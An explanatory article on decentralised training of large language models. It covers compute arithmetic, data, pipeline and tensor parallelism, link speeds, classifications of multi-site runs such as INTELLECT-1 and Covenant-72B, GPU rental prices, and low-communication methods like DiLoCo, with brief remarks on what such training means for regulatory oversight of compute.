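# Decentralised training of large language models: its kinds, its methods, and what it means for access to compute and for oversight

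## Why large language models are usually trained in one place

Decentralised training means training one large language model on machines in several places instead of in a single datacentre. The machines may all belong to one organisation, or independent owners may contribute them over the internet. Supporters hope it will let people without their own datacentre build large models, but it worries people who work on regulation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, pointed out in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the largest runs.

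Most developers still train their large models in one place, mainly because the machines have to exchange large amounts of data very often. The source of this traffic is easiest to see in a single training step.

### One training step

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers that text passes through in order. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training data for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

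Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The computer runs a portion of text, called a batch, through the model's layers (the forward pass) and measures how badly the model predicted each next token. It then works back through the layers (the backward pass) to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. A rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters a little, and the next batch goes through the adjusted model.

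The gradient therefore has as many entries as the model has parameters. Each step must also wait for the previous one to finish, so developers can divide the work within a step but cannot run steps in parallel. They can make each step bigger by using larger batches. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used batches of about half a million tokens and ran 250,000 steps. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, used batches of up to 63 million tokens, about 120 times as large, yet Epoch AI estimates that it trained for about 235,000 steps. Two runs are weak evidence by themselves, but Kaplan and colleagues had predicted from their fits that the best number of steps would barely rise as the compute budget grew.

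### How much arithmetic a run takes

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the total in FLOP, or floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). In *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind, the chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2. The backward pass has to compute two derivatives for each layer, one with respect to its parameters and one with respect to its inputs, so that the calculation can carry on into the layer before. Each derivative costs as much as the forward pass, which adds 4.

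Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. The company Prime Intellect used this many parameters and tokens for INTELLECT-1, which it trained on machines in several countries.

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in a text, but this matters little unless the text is very long. For a model that represents each token by about 8,000 numbers, attention outweighs the rest of the arithmetic only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, N is the number of parameters that a token uses. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the tables that translate the vocabulary into numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left them out and the later "Chinchilla" study counted them,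 as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. The choice matters little in big models. In Meta's Llama 2 13B, for example, the tables hold about 0.33 billion of the 13 billion parameters.

A single Nvidia H100, a common training chip, would take almost two years to perform 6 × 10²² FLOP at its top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic (SemiAnalysis, *Chip Specifications*). Real training runs never reach that speed. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, considered 52% of the theoretical speed a good result for a large cluster. They also estimated that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take 288 years on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip.

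Memory becomes a limit even sooner than training time. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, a developer has to store each parameter and two running averages, which together take about 10 bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for 8 billion parameters with nothing left over for intermediate results, so the 10-billion-parameter model does not fit. A 671-billion-parameter model needs 6.7 terabytes, all the memory of 84 such chips.

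### Three ways to divide the work

Developers therefore spread each step over many chips. The three main ways of doing this differ in what the chips must send one another and how often.

In data parallelism, every replica (a full copy of the model) processes a different part of the batch. The replicas then average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, which gives each of them the combined result, so they make the same update and stay identical. This exchange happens once per step, but the gradients are as large as the model, which means 40 gigabytes for 10 billion parameters at 32 bits each. Replicas can shorten the wait by sending the gradients of the last layers, which are ready first, while still computing those of the earlier layers.

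Whether the rest of the communication can be hidden behind computation depends on how much text each replica processes between exchanges. The payload stays the same size however long the replica computes, so processing more text leaves more time for sending. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, another chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook, gives the condition that the tokens per chip in each step must exceed the chip's speed in FLOP per second divided by its link speed in bytes per second. For Google's TPU v5p chips, with all their fast links in use, that means about 850 tokens. A single H100 running at top speed behind a 60 Mb/s home connection would need around 130 million tokens per step, twice the entire batch of DeepSeek-V3. Developers cannot simply enlarge the batch to match, because beyond a certain size more text per step improves the model very little.

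Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among machines. Each machine sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers, and gradients travel the other way in the backward pass. Each message is fairly small. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 13B, a sequence of 4,096 tokens produces about 42 megabytes of activations at each boundary between machines, whereas a full 16-bit gradient takes up 26 gigabytes. But messages must be sent throughout the training step, and a machine sits idle until the data it needs arrives. To reduce this idle time, engineers split the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. Narayanan and colleagues give the remaining idle time, as a fraction of the ideal computing time, as (p − 1)/m for p machines and m microbatches. With 8 machines and 8 microbatches, the fraction is 7/8, which nearly doubles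 the length of the step. With 64 microbatches, it falls to 11%.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's matrices and computes a partial result, and the chips must combine these results, in an operation called an all-reduce, before the calculation can continue. Narayanan and colleagues' version needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass for every microbatch, which makes 160 for a 40-layer model. If a long-distance connection delayed each one by a tenth of a second, the chips would wait 16 seconds per microbatch, not counting the time to move the data itself.

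Large runs combine all three kinds of parallelism. To train a model with a trillion parameters on 3,072 chips, Narayanan and colleagues used tensor parallelism within servers of eight chips, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism on top. Data-parallel traffic, though exchanged only once per step, used 13 terabytes per second between the two halves of the cluster, compared with 892 gigabytes per second for pipeline traffic. The team warned that slower links between servers would limit scaling. Even with fast links, a bad mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed.

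Fewer forms of parallelism are practical when the machines are scattered. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found that projects rely mainly on data and pipeline parallelism, because tensor parallelism requires too much communication for machines that are not very close together.

### How fast the links are

An H100 can exchange 3,600 gigabits (450 gigabytes) per second with the other chips in its server, according to SemiAnalysis, and 400 gigabits per second with the rest of the cluster, a ninth as fast. Dong and colleagues report speeds under 10 gigabits per second for machines contributed by independent owners, and between distant clusters the rate can drop to hundreds of megabits per second. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. The table applies these speeds to sending one 32-bit gradient of the 10-billion-parameter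 model once in one direction.

| Link | Speed | Time to send 40 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to chip inside a server | 3,600 Gb/s | 0.09 seconds |
| Chip to the rest of the cluster | 400 Gb/s | 0.8 seconds |
| Fast business internet connection | 10 Gb/s | 32 seconds |
| Distant clusters on a shared network (taking 300 Mb/s) | 0.3 Gb/s | 18 minutes |
| Home upload | 0.06 Gb/s | 1.5 hours |

The speed falls by a factor of 60,000 from top to bottom. The figure for distant clusters is for ordinary shared networks, and a firm that lays its own fibre can reach far higher speeds. MAREA, a single transatlantic cable, has a capacity of 200 terabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

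Delay is harder to reduce by spending money. A signal in fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre, so a distance of 1,000 kilometres adds 5 milliseconds each way, however much the owner spends. That delay hardly matters for one large exchange of data per training step, but it rules out tensor parallelism, which needs hundreds of small exchanges per step.

### Five thousand years on a home connection

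What would happen if someone ignored all this and ran ordinary data parallelism over home connections? Epoch AI worked through the case for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Every peer (one participant's machine or group of machines) must send a 32-bit gradient for 671 billion parameters and receive the combined one:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mb/s ≈ 8 days

Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates. At 8 days per update, that would take about 5,000 years. Epoch AI also calculated that if each synchronisation could take at most ten minutes, the largest model that could be trained would have about 600 million parameters.

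Nobody proposes to train this way. Peers could easily send 4 bits per parameter instead of 32, but with that change alone the exchanges would still take more than 600 years. To fit them into 100 days, a project would have to cut the traffic almost 20,000-fold in total, so most methods for slow links also let the replicas go many steps without synchronising.

In other respects the example is generous. It assumes that each peer can hold the whole model, but someone with a 60 Mb/s connection is unlikely to have 84 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which suits slow links badly under plain data parallelism. The computing per token depends on the parameters in use, while the gradient covers all of them, so the replicas do less work between exchanges than those of a dense model of the same size but have just as much data to send.

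### Why anyone leaves the single site

Given these numbers, developers need a strong reason to train anywhere but in one building or campus. For the largest firms, that reason is electricity. Epoch AI expects the power demand of frontier training to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with the largest runs reaching 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest utility in the United States, has said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would take work. Requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the grid take more than 55 months to process, and even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, has argued that firms will have to distribute training as datacentres approach the limits of the grid, though he thought the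 sites should be fairly close together (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*).

Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites and judged it feasible, but it still expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to spread a run only when they have no other option. More sites mean more links that can fail, more permits and more complicated engineering.

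Other developers have no cluster to begin with. Dong and colleagues note that the computing large models need is prohibitive for individual researchers and small laboratories. Companies such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research want to get round this by pooling existing machines. Their position is much harder than Microsoft's, because a firm that runs short of power in one place can pay for fibre to the next, whereas a project built on other people's machines has to use whatever connections their owners have.

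## The kinds of decentralised training and the machines they use

Most attempts to classify decentralised training start from the contrast between a firm that trains one model across its own datacentres and a project that trains one across other people's machines. Dong and colleagues organise their survey around this contrast. In what they call community-driven decentralisation, independent owners pool their resources, which may be researchers' own servers, rented cloud machines or volunteers' computers. In organisational decentralisation, a single well-resourced body, such as a technology company or a government, combines several clusters or datacentres that it manages. Community projects have to cope with slow links, mixed hardware and machines that disconnect without notice, while the large organisations spend more effort on energy use and on scheduling work across sites.

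*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) presents a grid for readers in AI policy, with the number of parties that contribute computing power on one axis and the number of places where it is located on the other.

| | One location | Several locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| Several parties | Multi-party centralised (no known example) | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1) |

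The empty cell is for a run in which several owners put their chips in the same building. Nobody seems to have tried this, although it would avoid the slow links.

The two papers use the word "decentralised" differently. Dong and colleagues use it for everything in the right-hand column, whereas Kryś and colleagues use it only for the bottom right cell and call the cell above it "distributed". GPT-4.5 is therefore decentralised only under Dong and colleagues' definition. Engineers long used "distributed" for any training on more than one GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training), but Kryś and colleagues consider that meaning obsolete because every frontier run now uses many GPUs. Other writers follow neither scheme. Epoch AI, for example, uses "decentralized" both for training across large companies' linked datacentres and for training over the internet.

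The broad sense suits a discussion of techniques because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, both kinds of run use the same ones. The narrow sense often matters more in a discussion of regulation. People who warn that decentralised training will escape regulators usually mean training on strangers' machines, and their warning may not apply to a company with five large and very visible datacentres.

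### Four questions that the labels run together

Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training on community-provided machines without a central coordinating entity, but their own example, INTELLECT-1, does not fit that definition. A company, Prime Intellect, organised the run, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a run for whitelisted participants, so someone must have controlled who could join. The grid still places INTELLECT-1 correctly if one counts contributors. Kryś and colleagues accept that no training protocol had become fully decentralised by 2025, so their definition described a goal more than an existing group of runs.

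Decentralised training runs differ in who owns the machines, who coordinates the work, who may join, and whether each peer holds the whole model. It helps to consider these separately.

Many projects rent their machines, which complicates the question of ownership. A company that rents GPUs from several cloud providers owns none of them but decides what they do for the length of the contract. For most purposes, the relevant owner is whoever can add a machine to the training run or remove it.

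Coordination can be centralised in two ways, which Kryś and colleagues call algorithmic and operational. A run is algorithmically centralised if one server combines all the updates. It is operationally centralised if an organisation assigns work to each GPU, monitors the machines and manages the resources. A project can have one without the other. The peers in INTELLECT-1 combined their updates among themselves in an all-reduce, with no master copy on a central server, but Prime Intellect still ran the project.

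A run may be whitelisted, meaning that someone approves each participant, or permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical requirements can take part. Those requirements can exclude far more people than a whitelist would.

The machines a project needs depend largely on whether each peer has to hold the whole model in memory. At 10 bytes per parameter, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold at most 2.4 billion parameters. A 72-billion-parameter model needs 720 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has only 640, but one with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has 1,440, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (2025). A project in which every peer holds such a model will therefore need something like eight B200s per peer.

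Alternatively, each peer can hold only part of the model. In pipeline parallelism, that part is a group of layers. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) proposes dividing mixture-of-experts models so that each peer handles only some of the experts (the parallel sub-networks), which lets GPUs with little memory join. With either method, the smallest machine in the network no longer limits the size of the model, but a pipeline requires constant traffic between the parts.

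The four answers vary more or less independently, as a few runs show.

| Run | Who controls the machines | Who coordinates | Who may join | What one peer holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | Meta | Meta | No outsiders | No separate peers; one datacentre |
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion | Several contributors | Prime Intellect | Approved participants | The whole model |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | Independent owners | A validator program, using a blockchain | Anyone with eight B200s | The whole model |
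| Orion-100B, 100 billion | Macrocosmos, as tenant | Macrocosmos | No outsiders | One of 16 groups of layers |
| Pluralis's open run, 7.5 billion | Owners of more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | Pluralis | Anyone with a suitable GPU | Some of the layers |

### Runs that fit the labels badly

Llama 3 is in the table because Dong and colleagues chose it as their case study of organisational decentralisation, but it is an odd choice. At one point they credit MAST, Meta's system for assigning jobs to datacentres around the world, with spreading the Llama 3 training across them. Elsewhere they report that all 16,000 GPUs were in a single datacentre, in groups of 3,072. Choosing the best datacentre for each job does not make one job run in several datacentres. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, which Kryś and colleagues mention, are better examples, although neither OpenAI nor Google has published the distances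 between its sites.

The survey lists DiLoCo under community-driven work, although it comes from Google DeepMind, which has ample datacentres. DiLoCo lets replicas train for hundreds of steps between exchanges, and its developers tested it on eight groups of 16 A100 chips with a model of 400 million parameters. The classification makes sense if the category is read as a set of difficulties, since DiLoCo deals with the slow links and failing machines that are common in community projects, but it is misleading about who did the work or who benefits. The same list includes DeDLOC, an open collaboration on 91 assorted devices, and Varuna, whose developers used 300 GPUs on cheap cloud machines.

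The same method can therefore be used in either kind of decentralised training, and only a particular run belongs to one kind or the other. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have both produced a lot of research on decentralised training, and suggests that one motive is to reuse older hardware and keep training despite faults. Any method that makes training work on strangers' machines will probably also help a company that trains across ageing clusters in different states.

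Orion-100B raises the opposite difficulty, because it technically resembles a volunteer network but, by the test of who controls the machines, was organisational training by a small organisation with no datacentre of its own. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, the company Macrocosmos's own account, describes 48 single A100s in five American datacentres. Each GPU held one slice of the model and communicated with the others over the open internet. Macrocosmos had rented every GPU, from several providers, and nobody else could take part. Cruz lists mixed hardware, untrusted contributors and consumer machines as future stages.

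Covenant-72B was open in that newcomers needed no approval, but Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to bring at least eight B200s. Cruz objects that this means "almost no one can join". He put the cost of a peer at about $50 an hour in mid-2026, and it has risen since. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports an hourly price of $9.52 per B200 in late November, which brings eight to $76 an hour, or about $55,000 for 30 days. Cruz is selling a rival approach, and his own run admitted no outsiders, but these prices support his point about who can afford to take part.

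Permissionless entry still has value when the equipment costs this much. Without a whitelist, no company can refuse a participant it dislikes or give a regulator a complete list of participants. The expense limits how many people can join a run much more than it determines who they are.

### Five sources of machines

Projects use company datacentres, reserved cloud capacity, interruptible cloud capacity, university clusters and consumer GPUs. Cloud prices vary by provider and contract, so it is fairest to compare reserved and interruptible rates for the same machine. The one used here is AWS's server with eight B200s, which is well documented. The reserved rate is the one the Miami Herald reported from July 2026, and the interruptible rate comes from Holori's price calculator, *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price*, as of April. For consumer cards, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* gives the lowest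 offers on the market in early September.

| Source | Memory | Links | Reliability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company datacentre | 640 GB per server with eight H100s | 400 Gb/s per chip | High: Llama 3's training was productive 90% of the time over 54 days | About $30 billion to build a one-gigawatt site |
| Reserved cloud | 1,440 GB per server with eight B200s | 3,200 Gb/s per server | Guaranteed for the booked period | $12.35 per B200 per hour |
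| Interruptible cloud | As above | As above, but machines may be far apart | Provider can reclaim the machine at short notice | $3.32 per B200 per hour |
| University cluster | Varies widely | Fast inside; usually under 10 Gb/s to other sites | Shared with other users, often with time limits | No market price |
| Consumer GPU | 24 to 32 GB per card | About 0.06 Gb/s upload from a home | Owner can switch it off at any time | From $0.06 (RTX 4090) or $0.14 (RTX 5090) per hour |

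The first two rows look alike because a large cloud provider rents out parts of the same kind of datacentre that it would build for itself. AWS sells reserved capacity as Capacity Blocks and places the machines in a block close together on a fast network, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* explains that customers pay in advance for anything from a day to several weeks, and can book up to eight weeks ahead. These blocks are ideal for training, but a customer who can afford a big enough one can train in one place and has little reason to decentralise.

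Interruptible machines, which AWS calls spot instances, are capacity that the provider has not sold at full price. The customer gets a large discount, but the provider may take the machine back at short notice. Dong and colleagues cite discounts of 60% to 90% off on-demand prices, and the Varuna team paid about a fifth of what dedicated servers would have cost. In April, Holori's calculator listed the eight-B200 server at $26.57 an hour as a spot instance, $49.22 on a three-year commitment and $89.72 on a one-year plan, with a spot interruption rate below 5%. The business is big enough that S&P Global Energy, best known for oil and power prices, now publishes daily prices for interruptible GPUs alongside on-demand ones.

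The discount saves money only if interruptions don't destroy too much work. When a machine disappears, the work since the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) is lost, and a replacement has to repeat it. The cost of a useful hour is the hourly price divided by the share of hours that produce lasting progress. At $26.57 an hour instead of $89.72, the spot server stays cheaper as long as more than about 30% of its hours are useful, which looks easy to achieve.

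An unavailable machine wastes more capacity if other machines have to wait for it. Suppose each peer is available 95% of the time, failures are independent, and there are no spares. Sixteen replicas that each hold the whole model lose on average 5% of their capacity, because the others keep working when one is missing. A model split over sixteen machines in a single pipeline runs only when all of them are up, which happens 0.95¹⁶ of the time, or 44%. Dong and colleagues warn of this kind of stall. Projects that split the model therefore need spare machines for each group of layers, which reduces the saving.

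University clusters are the hardest to put numbers on. Dong and colleagues count researchers' local servers among the resources that a community can pool, but they give no figures for the servers' memory, speed or cost. Researchers normally get time on a shared cluster through an allocation and a queue, so a university could contribute a lot of compute for three days and then drop out, predictably, when its job reaches the time limit.

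Consumer GPUs are cheap for what they can compute. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that 50 RTX 3080 gaming cards matched the throughput of about four H100s. The rents in the table are more doubtful, because GPUTable shows the lowest offer for each chip. On the same day, it listed an H100 at $0.158 an hour, about a nineteenth of the $2.95 that EconoTimes gives for late November. Such an offer may be for a single privately owned machine, available only briefly. Owners who contribute their own cards pay only for electricity. The main limits of consumer GPUs are their memory and the home internet connection, which explain why Pluralis had to split the 7.5-billion-parameter model it trained on this kind of hardware. That model needs about 75 gigabytes, more than twice what the largest card in the table holds.

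### What moving prices do to a run

GPU rental prices can change a great deal during a long training run. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, follows American rental data through the year. Rents for H100s and B200s fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter and then recovered. H200 rents jumped at the end of May, dropped by about a quarter, and then climbed to 143% above their January level by October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* uses the same data but reports a 160% rise for H200s, and a 35% rise for H100s rather than iXBT's 54%. It also describes 143% as the gap between actual rents and a standard depreciation schedule, so iXBT may have confused two measures. H200 rents more than doubled according to both articles.

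Even the price on a given day is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. For the B300, Nvidia's next chip after the B200, EconoTimes gives $10.85 in late November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives $7.19 from a different index at about the same time, down from $7.72 a month earlier. The head of the firm behind that index blamed the fall on new American export rules, which left Asian datacentres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese customers.

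List prices at the big providers change less often, but in large steps. AWS cut its on-demand price for H100 machines by up to 45% in June 2025 (*Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances*, 2025), but its reserved prices later rose. In January 2026 it raised the hourly price of a block with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80, and the July rate works out at $47.76, a rise of 38% in total in about six months. Customers pay the rate in force when they book (*Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*), so a team that books early can fix its costs for a few weeks.

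A team that rents by the hour has no such protection. If its rents rise by 143% and its budget stays the same, it gets about two-fifths of the machine time it had planned for. It can stop early, train a smaller model or look for cheaper machines. Dong and colleagues describe several systems for finding cheaper machines, including one that tracks spot prices across regions and moves the work to wherever it is cheapest. They also cite an experiment in which spot machines on four continents gave better value than either of two centralised alternatives.

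Switching machines also costs money, though. A machine that joins a run with a 72-billion-parameter model has to download at least the parameters, which take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At 500 megabits per second, this takes 38 minutes, during which the renter pays for the machine but earns nothing. Someone who switches every few hours to save 10% could easily end up worse off.

In a community-driven run, contributors decide for themselves when to leave. Anyone with a datacentre GPU could rent it out instead, and presumably more of them will when rents are high, unless the project pays them more. The run then takes longer to get through its data, which affects the training itself because developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the parameters, on a schedule fixed in advance for the expected number of steps. Fewer peers took part in Covenant-72B than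 the schedule assumed, so Lidin and colleagues held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps before lowering it again. They don't say why participation fell short, and price is only one possible reason.

### What mixed hardware does to a run

In ordinary data parallelism, each peer holds a replica of the model and waits for the slowest peer to finish. If one peer needs 20 minutes for its share of the text and another needs 40, the faster one is idle half the time. One remedy is to hand out unequal shares. DLion, for example, gives each device a batch that matches its capacity, so the faster peer would take two-thirds of the text and both would finish together. Unequal shares don't help a peer whose memory is too small for the model, so the project has to turn that peer away or choose a smaller model for everyone.

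The slowest group of layers in a pipeline limits the speed of all the others. The systems Petals and ATOM deal with this by giving weak machines fewer layers. SWARM instead assigns several machines to each group of layers and routes work among them during training, so that one fast GPU can receive results from several slow ones. If a machine drops out, the others on the same layers can carry on.

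Network connections vary as much as the chips do. Macrocosmos used the same model of GPU throughout Orion-100B, but a few peers with slow connections sometimes took much longer than the rest to upload their results, and the others had to wait. Some schedulers therefore measure the connections first and put the heaviest traffic on the fastest ones. This works best when the network is stable, but conditions on the open internet often change.

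Combining chips from different makers is even harder. Nvidia's GPUs run on its CUDA software and Huawei's Ascend chips on a system called CANN, and Dong and colleagues found that current frameworks rarely let the two work together. In practice, a pool of spare computing power described as global consists mostly of Nvidia chips.

So far the larger projects have mostly avoided mixed hardware by specifying the machine. INTELLECT-1 ran on H100s, Orion-100B ran on A100s, and Covenant-72B required each peer to have at least eight B200s, though some had more. Pluralis trained a model about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B on a mixture of consumer cards, and it lists unreliable machines, mixed hardware and slow communication as the main difficulties it had to solve.

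## Training full copies that synchronise rarely

The oldest way to reduce communication in data parallelism is to let each replica train alone for several steps before combining the results. Replicas that synchronise every 100 steps instead of after every step need a hundredth as many exchanges, but every peer must still hold the whole model.

### Local SGD

The simplest version is local SGD. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the basic training rule, which subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. All R replicas start from the same parameters θ. Replica r then repeats the step

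θᵣ ← θᵣ − γgᵣ

Each replica r takes H inner steps on its own data, updating its parameters by θᵣ ← θᵣ − γgᵣ, where gᵣ is the gradient for its current batch and γ is the learning rate. The replicas then average their parameters and start again from the average.

With H = 1, this is data parallelism, because averaging the parameters after one step from a common starting point gives the same result as averaging the gradients. With a larger H, the replicas drift apart as each fits its own training text, and the average of several good models is not guaranteed to be good.

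Researchers have invented this method more than once. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper about training on mobile phones, while *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 1993. The method didn't look promising for big models at first. A 2021 study of image recognition by Ortiz and colleagues concluded that local SGD has problems at scale, for example with 16 or more replicas.

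### DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, keeps the structure of local SGD but uses better optimisers. One round works as follows.

1. Each replica copies the shared parameters θ and takes H inner steps with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. It ends up with its own parameters θᵣ.
2. It subtracts these from the starting point to get its pseudo-gradient: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
3. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (1/R) Σ Δᵣ.
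4. The outer optimiser adds the average to its momentum, a fading sum of earlier rounds: m ← βm + Δ.
5. It then moves the shared parameters: θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).

Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate α to 0.7 and β to 0.9. With α = 1 and β = 0, the last step would give the plain average of the replicas, as in local SGD.

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would put the parameter at 0.92. In the first round of DiLoCo, the momentum m is also 0.08, so the parameter moves by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 0.106 and lands at 0.894, further than either replica moved it. If the average movement stayed the same every round, the momentum would build up until each outer step was seven times that movement.

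Little theory supports DiLoCo, so the case for it rests on experiments. Charles and colleagues point out that the outer optimiser treats the averaged pseudo-gradient as a gradient, although it is generally not the gradient of any function.

### The original experiment

In the main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on web text. They trained it conventionally for 24,000 steps and then made eight copies, each of which trained for another 64,000 steps in 128 rounds of 500. They made the task harder by grouping similar texts, so that each copy saw a different kind of text. The table compares DiLoCo with other ways of doing the last 64,000 steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. The times exclude communication.

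| Method | Exchanges | Time | Compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | None | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times as large | Every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | Every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | None | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than data parallelism with the same compute and a five-hundredth of the exchanges. The comparison probably didn't show data parallelism at its best, though. Charles and colleagues later found that ordinary data parallelism gets worse quickly as the batch grows, while DiLoCo tolerates large batches well. In the last row, a single replica that used the same compute on sequential steps reached a lower perplexity, and Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that DiLoCo saves time but is less efficient per FLOP.

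The method was robust to rarer synchronisation and lost updates. Going from 50 to 1,000 inner steps between synchronisations raised perplexity by only 2.9%. When each replica's update had a 50% chance of getting lost, perplexity rose by 2.1%. Adding replicas brought diminishing returns. With the text spread evenly, going from 8 to 64 replicas multiplied the compute by eight but lowered perplexity only from 15.08 to 14.95.

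DiLoCo alone doesn't make a home connection fast enough. Charles and colleagues simulated a 10-billion-parameter model on hardware that finishes a training step in 0.8 seconds. For the machines to spend half their time computing, data parallelism needed a link of about 105 Gb/s. DiLoCo needed 1.4 Gb/s with 100 inner steps and 0.5 Gb/s with 300, which is about eight times a typical home upload speed. With 300 inner steps, the machines needed 9 Gb/s to spend 95% of their time computing.

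### Sending updates in pieces and in fewer bits

In DiLoCo, the links are idle for hundreds of steps, then carry the whole model at once while the processors wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), a follow-up by Douillard and others, spreads this load. The replicas synchronise one group of parameters at a time, on a staggered schedule, and keep training while the data travel.

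This lowers the peak load but not the total traffic. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, tested the idea, combined with their own method, on a model with about a billion parameters. They split the layers into three groups and sent one group every 5 steps instead of all the layers every 15. The largest single transfer fell from 35 to 12 megabytes, and the final loss (prediction error on text held back from training) was the same to three decimal places.

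How much this would help a real run depends on how long the replicas compute between exchanges. In the INTELLECT-1 run, they computed for about 38 minutes and then, by Epoch AI's figures, spent 7 minutes synchronising. Epoch AI calculated how large a model could get before the exchange took too long to hide behind the computation. A model n times as large takes n times as long to send. Its developers would also want a batch n^0.3 times as large and, because the training data grow with the model, about n² times as much hardware. The computing time per round then changes by a factor of n × n^0.3 / n² = n^−0.7. Setting 7n equal to 38n^−0.7 gives n ≈ 2.7, which Epoch AI cautiously rounds down to 2.

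Quantisation reduces traffic by rounding each number to fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 sent 8 bits per value instead of 32, and Streaming DiLoCo sends 4. The INTELLECT-1 scheme, which Sarfi and colleagues also use, divides the range of values into equal bins and sends only the number of the bin each value falls into, along with a short table of the average value in each bin. With 2 bits there are only four bins, but in one test by Sarfi and colleagues the loss was 2.70 with both 2 bits and 32. With 1 bit it rose to 4.79.

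Synchronising every 500 steps with 4 bits per value cuts traffic 4,000-fold compared with sending 32 bits at every step. Training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take 5,000 years with ordinary data parallelism. With this reduction, communication alone would take about 16 months, which is still too slow. The estimate also assumes that both measures would work for a model that large.

### Sending only the largest changes

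Most entries in an update are small, so a replica can send only the largest few, a method called top-k sparsification. Discarding the rest would lose information, because a parameter that needs many small changes in the same direction might never get any of them. Replicas therefore keep a running total of what they haven't sent and add it to the next update. This is called error feedback.

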